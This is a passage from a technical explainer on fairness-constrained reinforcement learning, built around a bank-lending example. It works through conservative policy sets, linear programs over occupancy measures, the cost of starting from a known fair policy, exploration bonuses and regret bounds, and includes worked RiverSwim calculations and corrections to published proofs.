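They also show that the best fair policy sometimes has to be random, whereas an agent without a fairness condition can always do as well with a fixed action in each state. The fair policy needs little randomness, though. By a standard property of linear programs, some optimal solution has no more extra actions with positive probability, beyond one per state, than there are fairness conditions that hold with equality. With two groups and a positive threshold, at most one condition can hold with equality under the true model, so the bank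 needs to randomize in at most one combination of group, score and application number.

The bank does not know P or r, so it has to work with estimates. Satija and colleagues replace P by the estimated transition model P̂ in the flow condition. They also replace the fairness condition by

Σ dₕ(i, s, a) r⁺ₕ(i, s, a) − Σ dₕ(j, s, a) r⁻ₕ(j, s, a) ≤ ε for groups i and j in either order,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the optimistic and pessimistic rewards. The sums are then the optimistic return of one group and the pessimistic return of the other, so the program searches exactly the conservative policy set. The objective uses an optimistic version of the bank's reward, to encourage exploration.

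The bank calculates every confidence radius before the search begins, using past visits and not the policy under consideration. This makes r⁺ and r⁻ fixed numbers, so the problem remains linear. With 100 scores, ten applications, two groups and two decisions, there are 4,000 unknowns, 2,000 equations and two fairness conditions, which is a small problem for modern software. The bank has to solve a new version whenever its estimates change, which can happen every episode.

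The solution d describes what would happen in the estimated model and may be wrong about real applicants. This does not weaken the guarantee, which concerns the policy that the bank recovers from d. If nobody ever reaches a score under this policy in the estimated model, the division gives 0/0 and the program does not determine an action for that score. The bank can then choose any action and keep the guarantee, because the choice affects neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic return.

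### Policies that may not depend on the group

So far, the bank has been free to treat people with the same score differently based on their group. In the worked example, it grants every loan in group B and only 77 per cent of loans in group A. Laws against discrimination often forbid using group membership this way, so a lender may need a group-blind policy, which depends only on the score and the application number.

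A policy that ignores group membership can still produce unequal outcomes. In the loan simulation of Wen and colleagues, the group-blind policy was the most profitable but had a fairness gap of 0.42. A policy that they trained to keep the gap below 0.10 reduced the bank's reward only from 10.43 to 10.40.

The fairness theorem also applies to group-blind policies, so every group-blind policy in the conservative set is fair on the good event. Finding the best one is difficult. Linear programming requires the set of candidates to be convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate, and the set of occupancy measures of group-blind policies is generally not convex.

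We can see this in the earlier example with two applications. Everybody starts with a score of 5, borrowers repay with probability 0.8, and a rejection lowers the score of someone in group low with probability 0.6. Consider two group-blind policies:

- **Policy X** grants every first application and later grants loans at score 4.
- **Policy Y** rejects every first application and later rejects people at score 4.

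Under policy X, 20 per cent of each group default and return with a score of 4. Under policy Y, nobody in group high falls to 4, but 60 per cent of group low do. When the two occupancy measures are averaged, 10 per cent of group high reach score 4 and all of them receive a loan, while 40 per cent of group low reach score 4 and only a quarter of them receive one. The averaged policy therefore treats people with the same score differently depending on their group, even though X and Y are both group-blind.

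The bank could produce this average without looking at anybody's group by tossing a coin when a person first applies and then following X or Y for that person throughout. But it would have to remember the result of the toss, and the policies in this method depend only on the current situation. A person's group matters in the averaged policy because it indicates how the coin probably fell. For example, everyone from group high who has a score of 4 must have been treated under policy X.

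In the program, blindness would require the following for every pair of groups, every score and every step:

dₕ(i, s, grant) × dₕ(j, s, reject) = dₕ(j, s, grant) × dₕ(i, s, reject).

Here unknowns are multiplied by each other, so the condition is quadratic instead of linear. Deng and colleagues get the same kind of equation for a different reason. Their bank sees a person's features but not whether the person is qualified, so it has to treat people with the same features alike, whether or not they are qualified. They point out that optimisation problems with quadratic conditions are generally NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. They instead solve relaxed versions with a commercial optimiser.

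That result concerns quadratic programs in general and does not show that every group-blind problem is hard. At the first application, the condition is linear because the bank already knows how many people in each group have each score, so a problem with a single decision causes no difficulty. The condition is also linear if all groups start with the same scores and have the same transition probabilities, since every blind policy then produces the same occupancy measure in each group. In Satija and colleagues' setting, however, the groups differ in these respects.

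A bank can avoid the search by considering only a short list of simple rules, such as "grant at score c or above" for each possible c. The bank can easily calculate the certified gap of a given policy, blind or not, by working through the estimated model one step at a time. Testing a hundred such rules does not weaken the guarantee. The bank may miss a better blind policy not on its list, and it still has to record each applicant's group to calculate the gaps.

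### Comparing only qualified people

Demographic parity does not depend on whether applicants can repay. Two common alternatives take this into account. Equality of opportunity requires equal outcomes across groups among qualified people, and equalized odds also requires this among unqualified people.

Satija and colleagues handle equality of opportunity and equalized odds by splitting each group into separate qualified and unqualified groups. Two original groups become four, which form six pairs. For equality of opportunity, the bank keeps only the fairness conditions that compare the two qualified groups. For equalized odds, it also keeps those that compare the two unqualified groups. The rest of the program and the proof stay the same. Satija and colleagues present keeping all six pairs as demographic parity, but this would be stricter than the usual definition because qualified people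 would have to receive about as many loans as unqualified people in the same original group.

The extra groups make it harder to certify a policy. In the example with three scores and two applications, doubling the number of groups raises the factor 1 + |Z||S|H from 13 to 25. If half of each group is qualified, the bank also has half as many observations of each new group, which widens the radii by about 40 per cent. Together these changes multiply the allowance for error by roughly 2.7.

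This approach also assumes that a person's qualification, like their group, doesn't change during an episode. That is doubtful in lending, since a default or a rejection can affect whether a person is able to repay the next loan. One solution is to judge qualification only at the start, which Wen and colleagues allow for by comparing people according to their initial state. For instance, the bank could compare everybody who had a score of at least 6 when they first applied. Someone whose score later fell below 6 because of the bank's decisions would still count as qualified.

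Deng and colleagues instead update the qualification at every step and compare the shares of currently qualified people who receive a loan. Each share is a fraction whose denominator, the number of qualified people, depends on the bank's earlier decisions. The fairness condition compares two such fractions, so it is no longer linear. The shares are also hard to estimate when few people are qualified. The allowance for error in their theorem involves dividing by roughly the square of p, where p is the smallest estimated chance, over all states and actions, that a person is qualified at the next step. If p is one in ten, this division makes the allowance at least 100 times larger.

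### Fairness on several tasks

A policy that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another. If the bank grants every application, both groups receive the same number of loans. But members of group low tend to start with lower scores, so they default on more of those loans.

Song and colleagues extend the conservative set to cover several measures, which they call tasks. The tasks share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each has its own reward. A policy belongs to the set if its certified gaps are at most ε in both directions, for every pair of groups and on every task. With four groups and three tasks, that makes 36 conditions. The multi-task set is the overlap of the single-task sets, and the proof of fairness repeats the earlier argument for each task. All the conditions are linear in the occupancy measure, so the agent can still use linear programming to find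 the policy in the set that maximises the total return over all groups and tasks.

Adding tasks does not widen the confidence radius, because Song and colleagues assume that rewards are noiseless and a single observation reveals each one exactly. The radius therefore has to cover only errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which all tasks share. If the rewards were noisy, the agent would have to divide δ among more statements, and the radius would grow slightly with the number of tasks. Song and colleagues also use the same threshold for every task, which makes sense only if the rewards are on comparable scales. The proof would also work with a separate threshold for each task.

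They tested whether the extra conditions matter in RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer tries to move up a river through seven positions. Two groups of swimmers have different transition probabilities. One task rewards reaching the far end, and the other rewards swimming past the third position. An agent that used the single-task method of Satija and colleagues on the first task had a fairness gap similar to the multi-task agent's on that task. On the second task, its gap clearly exceeded the threshold, even though both tasks reward swimming in the same direction. The single-task certificate covered only the first reward, so this result doesn't contradict it. However, each additional task removes policies from the set, so an agent that has to be fair on many tasks may need much more data before any policy qualifies.

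## When does the set contain any policy at all?

The conservative policy set can be empty because no fair policy exists, or because the agent has too little data to certify one. More data can help only if a fair policy exists, so we begin with a bank that knows the true transition model.

### When a fair policy exists

Let m(z) be the lowest return that any policy gives a member of group z, and M(z) the highest. The bank can reach every return in between, because mixing the occupancy measures of two policies mixes their returns in the same proportion. If policies may depend on the group, the bank can also choose each group's return separately. Call the largest of the lowest returns a, and the smallest of the highest returns b. A fair policy then exists exactly when

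a − b ≤ ε.

The condition is necessary because, under any policy, the group whose lowest return is a gets at least a, and the group whose highest return is b gets at most b. The gap between them is therefore at least a − b. If that is more than ε, every policy is unfair.

The condition is sufficient. If a is at most b, every group can receive exactly a, and the gap is zero. If a exceeds b by no more than ε, every group can receive some return between b and a, because its lowest return is at most a and its highest is at least b. These returns all lie within ε of each other.

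In the lending model, every group can receive anything from no loans to H loans, so a fair policy exists for any threshold, even zero. With other measures, there may be no fair policy. Suppose the bank compares people's chances of being in good standing, and its decisions can bring this chance to between 0.6 and 0.8 in group A but only to between 0.3 and 0.4 in group B. The gap is then at least 0.2, so no policy can meet a threshold of 0.15, however much data the bank has.

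For group-blind policies, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to people in group A and 0.5 to people in group B, while a rejection is worth 0.5 to group A and 0 to group B. A bank that rejects group A and lends to group B gives everyone 0.5, so the gap between the groups is zero. But every group-blind policy has a gap of 0.5, however often it lends.

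Several tasks can also conflict. Suppose one action gives group A a return of 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, another action does the reverse, and group B always gets 0.9 on both. The bank can close the gap on either task alone, but the smallest gap it can guarantee on both is 0.4, which it achieves by choosing each action half the time.

The learning method of Satija and colleagues requires some fair policy to have a gap strictly below ε, so that the agent has room to deviate from it. This rules out a threshold of zero, although their definition of fairness allows one.

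### Why the set is empty at first

Now suppose the bank has to rely on estimates. For any two groups i and j, a policy π in the conservative set must keep the certified gaps in both directions within ε. Adding these two conditions and regrouping the terms gives

[J⁺(π; i) − J⁻(π; i)] + [J⁺(π; j) − J⁻(π; j)] ≤ 2ε.

Each bracket is the distance between one group's upper and lower bounds, which we can call the group's width. The widths of the two groups must therefore add up to at most 2ε. As we saw earlier, the width for group i is 2(1 + |Z||S|H)Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is the total confidence radius that the policy is expected to collect. The condition is therefore

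(1 + |Z||S|H)(Bᵢ + Bⱼ) ≤ ε.

Before the first episode, every confidence radius is √C, which is greater than 1. The first decision alone makes Bᵢ and Bⱼ greater than 1, so the left-hand side is greater than 2|Z||S|H. The threshold is at most H, because no two returns can differ by more than H. So the set starts empty in every problem, even if almost every policy is fair.

For a policy to be in the set, its estimated gap plus half the sum of the widths must stay within ε. Meeting the width condition guarantees this only for a policy whose estimated gap is zero.

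How much data the agent needs depends heavily on how it calculates the bounds. In the example with two applications and 10,000 visits to every combination, the adjusted rewards of Satija and colleagues gave group low a width of 2.24 loans. This is far too wide, because with a threshold of 0.1 the widths of the two groups can total at most 0.2. Using the lowest and highest returns among all plausible models instead gave group low a width of about 0.07. If the width for group high is similar, the total is about 0.14, and a policy qualifies if its estimated gap is below roughly 0.03.

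### Starting from a policy known to be fair

While the set is empty, the agent relies on its starting policy, π0. Satija and colleagues assume that the fairness gap of π0 is at most ε0, which is known to the agent and smaller than ε. The margin is η = ε − ε0.

For lending, a starting policy is easy to find. Rejecting every application is as fair by this measure as granting every one, and it costs the bank nothing, but it gives no information about repayment. Tossing a coin for each application, whatever the score, might be better. Both groups then receive H/2 loans on average, and the bank observes the effects of both granting and rejecting applications.

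Random decisions are not always fair. Satija and colleagues criticise Wen and colleagues for assuming that an agent can explore fairly by choosing every action with equal probability. In a maze, for example, random movement may get members of one group to the goal much sooner than members of another. For their test in RiverSwim, Satija and colleagues calculated π0 from the true transition model, which a real agent would not know.

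Before each episode, the agent calculates the certified gaps of π0 in both directions for every pair of groups. If any gap exceeds (ε + ε0)/2, the agent runs π0 for that episode. Otherwise, it chooses a policy from the conservative set. In that case the set contains π0, because every certified gap of π0 is below ε. It also contains infinitely many policies close to π0, because a small enough change to a policy changes its certified gaps only slightly.

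The limit in this test is halfway between ε0 and ε, which leaves half of the margin for errors in the estimates and half for deviating from π0. A limit of ε0 might be impossible to meet, because on the good event a certified gap is never smaller than the true difference. With a limit of ε, the agent could switch when π0 barely qualified, leaving almost no room to try other policies.

The test is stricter than fairness requires. Other policies may qualify before π0 passes, but the agent keeps running π0. An agent that switched as soon as the linear program had a solution would be just as fair, because the fairness theorem covers every policy in the set. The stricter test helps bound regret. The agent may also have to return to π0 after switching, because new data can raise the estimated gap or make little-known states look more likely.

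A known margin in fact allows some exploration without any data, although the algorithm does not use it this way. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin before each episode and follows some arbitrary policy with probability α and π0 otherwise. The arbitrary policy has a gap of at most H, so the mixture has a gap of at most (1 − α)ε0 + αH. This is within the threshold if

α ≤ (ε − ε0)/(H − ε0).

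In the example with two applications, where the threshold is 0.1 and π0 treats the groups equally, the bank could apply any policy it liked to one applicant in twenty. But the mixture is fair only as an average over the coin toss, and the arbitrary policy may treat the groups very unequally.

### How long the agent keeps its starting policy

Satija and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of episodes in which the agent has to run π0. Their argument, adapted from Liu and colleagues, rests on comparing two estimates of the same quantity.

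Let n be the number of episodes in which π0 fails the test because its certified gap of group i over group j is too large. In each of these episodes, the certified gap exceeds (ε + ε0)/2, while the true difference is at most ε0. The certified gap therefore exceeds the true difference by more than η/2 in each episode, and by more than nη/2 in total.

But the excess cannot keep growing at this rate, because each episode adds data. If the agent visits a single combination n times, the radii at those visits are √C, √(C/2), √(C/3) and so on, and their sum is at most about 2√(Cn). Spreading the visits over many combinations makes the sum larger, but it still grows only with √n. The total excess is therefore at most A₀ + A₁√n, where A₀ and A₁ depend on the size of the problem. A₀ is needed because the agent calculates its bounds in the estimated model but collects its data in the real one.

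Putting the two together gives nη/2 < A₀ + A₁√n. Since n grows faster than √n, this can hold only up to some limit, and a little algebra shows that

n ≤ 4A₀/η + 4A₁²/η².

Apart from logarithms and constants, A₀ and A₁² are both of the order of H⁴|Z|³|S|³|A|. There are at most |Z|² pairs of groups, so the total number of episodes under π0 is at most of the order of

H⁴|Z|⁵|S|³|A| / min{η, η²}.

When the margin is below 1, this limit grows with the inverse square of the margin, so reducing the margin from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the limit by 100. The limit depends on the number of episodes K only through logarithms, so a bank that lends for ten times as long does not have to keep its starting policy for ten times as long. The number of states has a much larger effect, since ten times as many credit scores make the limit a thousand times larger.

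Unequal group sizes also cause delay, because most of the data concern the group that the bank already knows better. If nine in ten applicants belong to group high, and the groups otherwise visit the same combinations equally often, meeting the width condition takes about 2.2 times as many applicants as with equal groups.

Song and colleagues use the same test for several tasks and run π0 until it passes on all of them. The corresponding term in their regret bound is proportional to the number of tasks, but this factor looks avoidable. Rewards in their model are deterministic, so the allowance has to cover only errors in the estimated transitions, which all tasks share. An allowance small enough to guarantee that π0 passes on one task therefore guarantees that it passes on all of them.

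Tables of counts become impractical for problems with very many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models, in which a list of d features describes each state and action. Its algorithm keeps a single expected total above a limit in every episode, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm also needs a policy known to be safe by some margin ξ.

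Kitamura and colleagues first analyse a problem with one decision per episode. Their agent runs the safe policy only while the error allowance for that policy exceeds ξ/2, which they prove happens at most about d²/ξ² times, ignoring logarithms and constants. This bound depends on the number of features d instead of the number of states, but it depends on the margin ξ in the same way as before. The 1/ξ² growth may be unavoidable, since they cite a lower bound on regret of the same order for such problems.

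They also calculate how far the agent can move away from the safe policy. Let u₀ be twice the allowance for the safe policy, and u₁ twice the allowance for the best policy that meets the limit. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability

(ξ − u₀)/(ξ − u₀ + u₁)

is certain to qualify. If ξ is 1, u₀ is 0.5 and u₁ is 4.5, this probability is one in ten. The agent does not know the best policy and never computes the mixture, which serves only to prove that the set contains something worthwhile. The result covers one limit in one environment. A fairness gap needs at least two limits, one in each direction, so it would take further work to apply the method to groups.

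### How much data RiverSwim would need

We can put numbers on these conditions using Satija and colleagues' RiverSwim settings, which have two groups, seven states, two actions and ten steps, with K = 20,000 and δ = 0.1. The starting policy has a gap of 0.1 and the margin is 1.0, so the threshold is 1.1.

These values give C = log(3.136 × 10⁹), or about 21.9, and 1 + |Z||S|H = 141. Suppose the agent has visited every combination of group, state, action and step equally often. Every radius is then the same, and each group collects ten of them in an episode. The width condition becomes

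141 × 20β ≤ 1.1,

so β can be at most 0.00039. Since β = √(C/N), the number of visits N must be at least 144 million for every combination.

The test for π0 is stricter because its limit is 0.6 instead of 1.1, and the estimated gap uses up part of that 0.6. The table shows how many visits to each combination are required. Its last column multiplies the radius by 0.0003, as in the experiments of Satija and colleagues.

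| Condition | Visits with the full radius | Visits with the scaled radius |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy might qualify | 144 million | 13 |
| π0 passes, estimated gap 0 | 483 million | 44 |
| π0 passes, estimated gap 0.1 | 696 million | 63 |

Dropping the simplifying assumption of equal counts does not help much. The agent takes each step once per episode, so no count for a group can exceed the number of episodes with that group. Even if all swimmers in a group followed the same path, the agent would need 144 million episodes with each group before any policy could qualify. Planning for that many episodes would also increase K, the planned number of episodes, in the logarithm, which raises the figure to about 209 million.

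In their experiment, Satija and colleagues assumed that the transitions are the same at every step and pooled the counts across steps, so a count can rise by ten in one episode. The minimum is then about 14 million episodes with each group, which is still 700 times as many as they ran.

With the scaled radius, the set is no longer empty, but the fairness theorem does not apply to it. The scaled radius allows for an error of at most 0.0004 in a probability estimated from 13 visits. But that estimate can only be a multiple of 1/13. If the true probability is 0.6, the nearest possible estimate is 8/13, or about 0.615, and its error is about 40 times the scaled radius.

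Even after π0 has passed the test with the full radius, the set may contain little else of interest. Suppose no member of a group has ever tried a certain action at some step. That action's radius is √C, or about 4.7, so the allowance for using it once is 141 × 4.7, or about 660. A policy that has just passed has 0.5 to spare, which is half the margin, so it could include the untried action with a probability of only about 1 in 1,300. By contrast, the simple coin-toss argument lets the agent follow any policy in about one episode in ten. A starting policy that already tries every action is therefore much more useful than one that is only fair.

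### Learning without a known fair policy

Satija and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a known fair policy is a strong assumption. A small example shows that an agent without one cannot guarantee fairness in its first episode. Suppose two treatments work for group B but only one of them works for group A, and the agent does not know which. Let the return be the chance that the treatment works, and let the threshold be below 0.5. A fair policy exists, because the agent could give group A the treatment that works.

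If the agent's first policy gives group A the first treatment with probability p, the gap is 1 − p if that treatment is the one that works and p if it is not. At least one of these gaps is 0.5 or more, so every policy is unfair in at least one of the two cases. The agent cannot tell from its observations which case it is in. Choosing the policy at random does not help, because in one of the two cases the chance of choosing an unfair policy is still at least one half.

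An agent without a starting policy can therefore at best limit its total unfairness. Satija and colleagues note that the methods of Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta would allow this, with violations becoming rarer over time. Liu and colleagues do better for a single cost. Their algorithm's total violation stays below a fixed number however long it runs. The agent must know that a safe policy exists and how far that policy's cost is below the limit, but it need not know any safe policy itself.

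In each episode, the algorithm maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty weight times an optimistic, and therefore low, estimate of the cost. It also tightens the cost limit by a buffer that shrinks over the episodes. The penalty weight rises when the estimated cost is above the tightened limit and falls when it is below.

The buffer makes up for violations caused by underestimating the cost. Over K episodes, the total underestimate is at most about 8H²√(|S|³|A|K log(K/δ′)), where δ′ is δ divided by a number that depends on the size of the problem. The buffers add up to about 10 in the same units. In the long run, the agent therefore stays far enough below the limit to cancel out earlier violations.

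This cancellation is a serious weakness if we use the method for fairness. Suppose the bank favours group A by one loan in every odd episode and group B by one loan in every even episode. The average difference is zero in both directions, so the total violation is zero. Yet with a threshold of 0.1, every episode is unfair. Liu and colleagues did not design the algorithm for groups, and a version for fairness would have to count violations without letting them offset each other.

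The fixed number can also be enormous. Their bound allows for a nearly maximal violation in every episode until the buffer shrinks to half the margin. By their formula, this takes about 26 billion episodes for seven states, two actions, ten steps, a margin of 1 and δ = 0.1.

### When the margin is unknown

A bank might believe that its starting policy is fair without knowing the exact fairness gap. Liu and colleagues show that an upper bound on the starting policy's cost is enough, and the same reasoning works for a fairness gap. If the bank is sure that the gap is at most half the threshold ε, it can set ε0 to ε/2. Setting ε0 higher than necessary does not make the agent unfair, but it reduces the margin and keeps the agent on its starting policy for longer.

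If the bank has no such bound, it can run the policy and measure the gap. Kitamura and colleagues mention this option for an unknown safety margin and expect it to take only a little extra time. The simplest way is to average the total rewards that members of each group receive. With ten steps and observed rewards between 0 and 1, about 3,500 episodes with each group are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate the gap to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. Certifying the same policy through the estimated transition model took hundreds of millions of visits in the RiverSwim calculation. The direct average needs far less data because it concerns only one policy, whereas the model has to support bounds for every policy.

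Measuring the gap this way is safe only if the policy is fair. If it isn't, the bank finds out only after treating several thousand people unfairly. But many lenders already have records of past decisions and can calculate the averages from those without exposing anyone new to the policy.

Satija and colleagues also propose extracting a starting policy from past data, provided that a fair policy generated the data. They expect recent methods for combining past data with new experience to yield an approximately fair policy, but leave that policy's effect on the guarantees to future work.

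Suppose that in every state, matching the copy's action probabilities to the original policy's would require moving a total probability of at most κ between actions. A changed decision at step h can alter the rest of the return by at most H − h + 1. Over all H steps, each group's return therefore changes by at most κH(H + 1)/2, and the gap between groups by at most κH(H + 1). With ten steps, keeping the error in the gap below 0.5 requires κ to be at most 0.0045, so the copy must reproduce every decision probability to within about half a percentage point. This is a worst-case requirement, but it would be hard to meet if loan officers relied on impressions that they never recorded. A bank that can continue its existing policy does not need a copy.

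Satija and colleagues remark that a practitioner can also obtain a starting policy by taking any existing policy they regard as fair and choosing the threshold ε so that it qualifies. This is convenient, but it makes the standard depend on current practice. If a bank now gives one group 0.5 more loans than the other and sets ε at 0.6, the algorithm can certify every policy the bank adopts while the disparity stays at 0.5.

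The threshold may itself be uncertain, for instance if a regulator defines it as a share of the average number of loans, which the bank has to estimate. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* studies constrained MDPs in which the agent learns the thresholds from noisy observations. The agent can tighten each threshold by its estimation error to be cautious, or loosen it by the same amount to be bold. With high probability, every policy that meets the tightened thresholds also meets the true ones, and every policy that meets the true thresholds also meets the loosened ones.

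Cautious limits make an empty set more likely. The paper requires the total to be at least the limit, and before the first visit the paper's error bound equals H, the largest total a policy can reach. No policy can then exceed the cautious limit, so none can meet it with any margin, yet the theory assumes that a policy with some margin exists. The final guarantee also allows a total violation that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so an agent that must be fair from the first episode still needs a fixed threshold and a policy known to meet it.

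## How does the agent find a good policy inside the set, and what does caution cost?

Every policy in the conservative set is fair on the good event, so the bank can choose among them based on profit. But if it always chose the policy with the highest estimated profit, it could keep choosing a poor one. To prevent this, Satija and colleagues add a large bonus for uncertainty to the bank's estimated reward. They prove that with this bonus, the bank's average loss compared with the best fair policy shrinks to zero.

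### Why the highest estimate is a poor guide

Suppose people with a certain score repay with probability 0.9. With interest of 0.2 on a principal of 1, each loan earns the bank 0.08 on average. In ten loans, there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more defaults. If that happened, the bank would estimate the chance of repayment at 0.8 or less and expect to lose at least 0.04 per loan. If it maximised estimated profit, it would stop lending at that score and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

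The usual remedy is optimism, so the bank adds wβ to its estimated reward, where β is the confidence radius and w = 1 + |Z||S|H is the multiplier it already uses for the applicants' returns. On the good event, every policy's optimistic profit is then at least its true profit. If the bank can choose any policy, the one it chooses has an optimistic profit at least as high as the best policy's true profit. The chosen policy therefore either does well or collects data that lower its optimistic profit.

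This reasoning fails if the best fair policy is not in the set. For example, suppose a bank makes one decision per applicant, with a fairness threshold of 0.2 and a margin of 0.1. It can use any of three policies or choose among them at random with weights it sets. It knows the returns of two policies exactly, but the third relies on an action the bank has hardly tried. For simplicity, we assume the bank's estimates for the third policy happen to be correct.

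| Policy | True profit | Optimistic profit | True gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Familiar policy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar policy | 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The unfamiliar policy is fair and the most profitable, but its certified gap is too large. For every applicant it handles under this policy, the bank must handle 4.5 under the starting policy to keep the average certified gap from exceeding 0.2. Compared with using the familiar policy for all of them, the one applicant adds 0.425 to the optimistic profit, and the other 4.5 reduce it by 0.9. The bank therefore keeps using the familiar policy, so it learns nothing about the untried action and loses 0.2 per applicant forever.

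A larger bonus solves this problem. Satija and colleagues give the bank an exploratory reward of

ℓ̂ + αβ, with α = w + 8Hw/η,

where ℓ̂ is the bank's average observed reward and η is the margin. In the example, this bonus is 81 times the ordinary one. The unfamiliar policy now looks so attractive that the bank uses it as often as the set allows, for two applicants in eleven. The data from these applicants reduce the certified gap, so the bank can use the policy more and more.

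The bonus appears only in the objective of the linear program, so its size has no effect on fairness. In RiverSwim, with the settings used earlier, the bonus for an untried action is about 53,000, while no policy can earn more than 10 per episode. Early on, the agent therefore chooses policies from the set almost entirely to gain information.

### The steps of one episode

The agent starts with the policy π0, its gap bound ε0, the threshold ε, the number of episodes K and the allowed chance of failure δ. All visit counts are zero. In each episode, it does the following:

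1. Use the earlier episodes to estimate the transition probabilities and both rewards, and calculate every confidence radius.
2. Calculate the optimistic and pessimistic rewards for applicants, and the exploratory reward for the bank.
3. Calculate the certified gaps of π0 for every pair of groups, in both directions. If any of them exceeds (ε + ε0)/2, choose π0 and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, solve the linear program for the policy in the conservative set with the highest exploratory return.
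5. Apply the chosen policy to the next person for H steps, and record the states, actions and rewards.
6. Update the visit counts.

For their RiverSwim experiment, Satija and colleagues changed this loop to save computing time. Their agent updates its estimates and policy only when some visit count has doubled. This doesn't weaken the fairness guarantee, because bounds from older data remain valid on the good event.

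### Splitting the regret

Let R(π) be the bank's true return under policy π, and R̃(π) its exploratory return, which the agent calculates in the estimated model. Let π* be the best fair policy and πₖ the policy in episode k. Liu and colleagues split the regret into three sums, and Satija and colleagues do the same:

- **Waiting:** R(π*) − R(π0), summed over the episodes in which the agent has to use π0.
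- **Exclusion:** R(π*) − R̃(πₖ), summed over all other episodes.
- **Estimation error:** R̃(πₖ) − R(πₖ), summed over the same episodes as the exclusion loss.

The exclusion and estimation terms add up to the true loss R(π*) − R(πₖ), because R̃(πₖ) cancels. The waiting loss is at most H per episode, and the bound on the number of waiting episodes depends on K only through logarithms. The main task is to show that the exclusion loss is never positive, even when π* is not in the set.

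### Mixing the best fair policy with the starting policy

We begin with two groups of equal size and an episode in which π0 has passed its test. Let G(π) be the certified gap of group i over group j under policy π, and let Δ be the amount by which G(π*) exceeds the true difference under π*. Since π* is fair, G(π*) is at most ε + Δ. Since π0 passed its test, G(π0) is at most (ε + ε0)/2, which equals ε − η/2.

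Imagine that the bank tosses a weighted coin and follows π* with probability γ and π0 otherwise. The certified gap of this mixture is

γG(π*) + (1 − γ)G(π0) ≤ ε + γΔ − (1 − γ)η/2.

The right-hand side is at most ε as long as γ(η + 2Δ) ≤ η. The mixture is therefore certain to satisfy the condition if

γ = η/(η + 2Δ).

The gap of j over i gives the same formula with its own Δ, and using the larger Δ satisfies both conditions. With a margin of 0.1 and a Δ of 0.45, γ is 1/10. The bank in the example could use a γ of up to 2/11 because its starting policy's certified gap was well below the test's limit.

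The mixture is not an allowed policy because it depends on a remembered coin toss, but some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure in the estimated model. The set therefore contains a policy with the same calculated returns.

The agent's chosen policy πₖ has the highest exploratory return in the set. We assume that the bank's rewards lie between 0 and 1, which may require rescaling its profits, so the exploratory return of π0 is not negative. Therefore

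R̃(πₖ) ≥ γR̃(π*) + (1 − γ)R̃(π0) ≥ γR̃(π*).

The exclusion loss is zero or negative if γR̃(π*) is at least R(π*). Inserting the formula for γ turns this into

η[R̃(π*) − R(π*)] ≥ 2ΔR(π*).

Both sides depend on how much uncertainty π* involves. Let B be the total confidence radius that π* collects per applicant in the estimated model, averaged over the two groups. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the bonus raises the return of π* by at least (α − w)B. The excess Δ is at most 4wB, by the earlier bound on certified gaps, and R(π*) is at most H. The inequality therefore holds if

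η(α − w)B ≥ 8wBH.

B cancels, leaving the bonus α = w + 8Hw/η that Satija and colleagues use. The argument works however little the bank knows about π*, because the uncertainty that keeps π* out of the set also raises its bonus. Liu and colleagues devised this argument for a single cost, where 4Hw/η is enough because only one return is uncertain.

### More than two groups

With more than two groups, Satija and colleagues apply the argument to one pair at a time. They assume that the policy with the highest exploratory return over all groups also does at least as well as the mixture on each pair. This is true for two groups, because the only pair includes everybody, but it can fail for three.

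Suppose the mixture has exploratory returns of 6, 6 and 2 in groups A, B and C, and another policy in the set has returns of 3, 6 and 6. The agent ranks the other policy higher because its total is 15 rather than 14, but its total for groups A and B is only 9, compared with 12 for the mixture. The published proof also calculates γ from a single fairness condition, so the mixture might violate one of the others.

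We can repair the argument by using the largest Δ over all pairs and directions to calculate a single γ. The mixture then satisfies every condition, and we can compare total returns over all groups, which is what the agent actually maximises. The bonus must be larger, though, because the uncertainty may be concentrated in two groups while the bank's return averages over everyone. If p is the smallest group's share of applicants, the repaired argument needs

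α = w + 4Hw/(ηp).

With two groups of equal size, p is 1/2 and this is the published bonus. With |Z| equal groups, the part added to w must be |Z|/2 times as large as in the published formula, or twice as large for four groups. It must also be larger when the groups are unequal, even if there are only two. If one applicant in ten belongs to group low, it must be five times as large.

If the bank weights each group's return by its share of applicants, as Satija and colleagues do for unequal groups, the same calculation shows that their published bonus is large enough for any number of groups, but this weighting changes what fairness means.

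This problem affects only the regret bound. A related inconsistency is that the bound in the lemma on estimation error contains |Z|⁵ and |Z|⁴, while the lemma's proof gives |Z|³ in both places. The larger bonus for equal groups would produce exactly the powers in the lemma.

### What the regret bound says

The remaining loss comes from exaggerated estimates. The exploratory return exceeds the true return by at most α + w times the total confidence radius that the policy collects in the estimated model. As in the count of episodes under π0, n visits to one combination of group, state, action and step contribute at most about 2√(Cn) to this total. Over K episodes, the agent makes HK visits to H|Z||S||A| combinations. The sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is then about

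2H√(C|Z||S||A|K).

Multiplying this by α, which is roughly 8|Z||S|H²/η, gives the main term of the regret bound. Differences between the estimated and true models add smaller terms. The theorem of Satija and colleagues states that regret is at most of the order of

(H³/η)√(|Z|³|S|³|A|K) + H⁵|Z|⁵|S|³|A| / min{η, η²},

ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the second term comes from waiting. For a single cost, Liu and colleagues have the same bound without the factors of |Z|. The table shows how much each term grows when one quantity changes.

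| Change | Main term | Fixed term |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many episodes | 3.2 times | logarithms only |
| Twice as many steps | 8 times | 32 times |
| Twice as many groups, published bonus | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| Twice as many equal groups, larger bonus | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| Half the margin, if it is below 1 | 2 times | 4 times |

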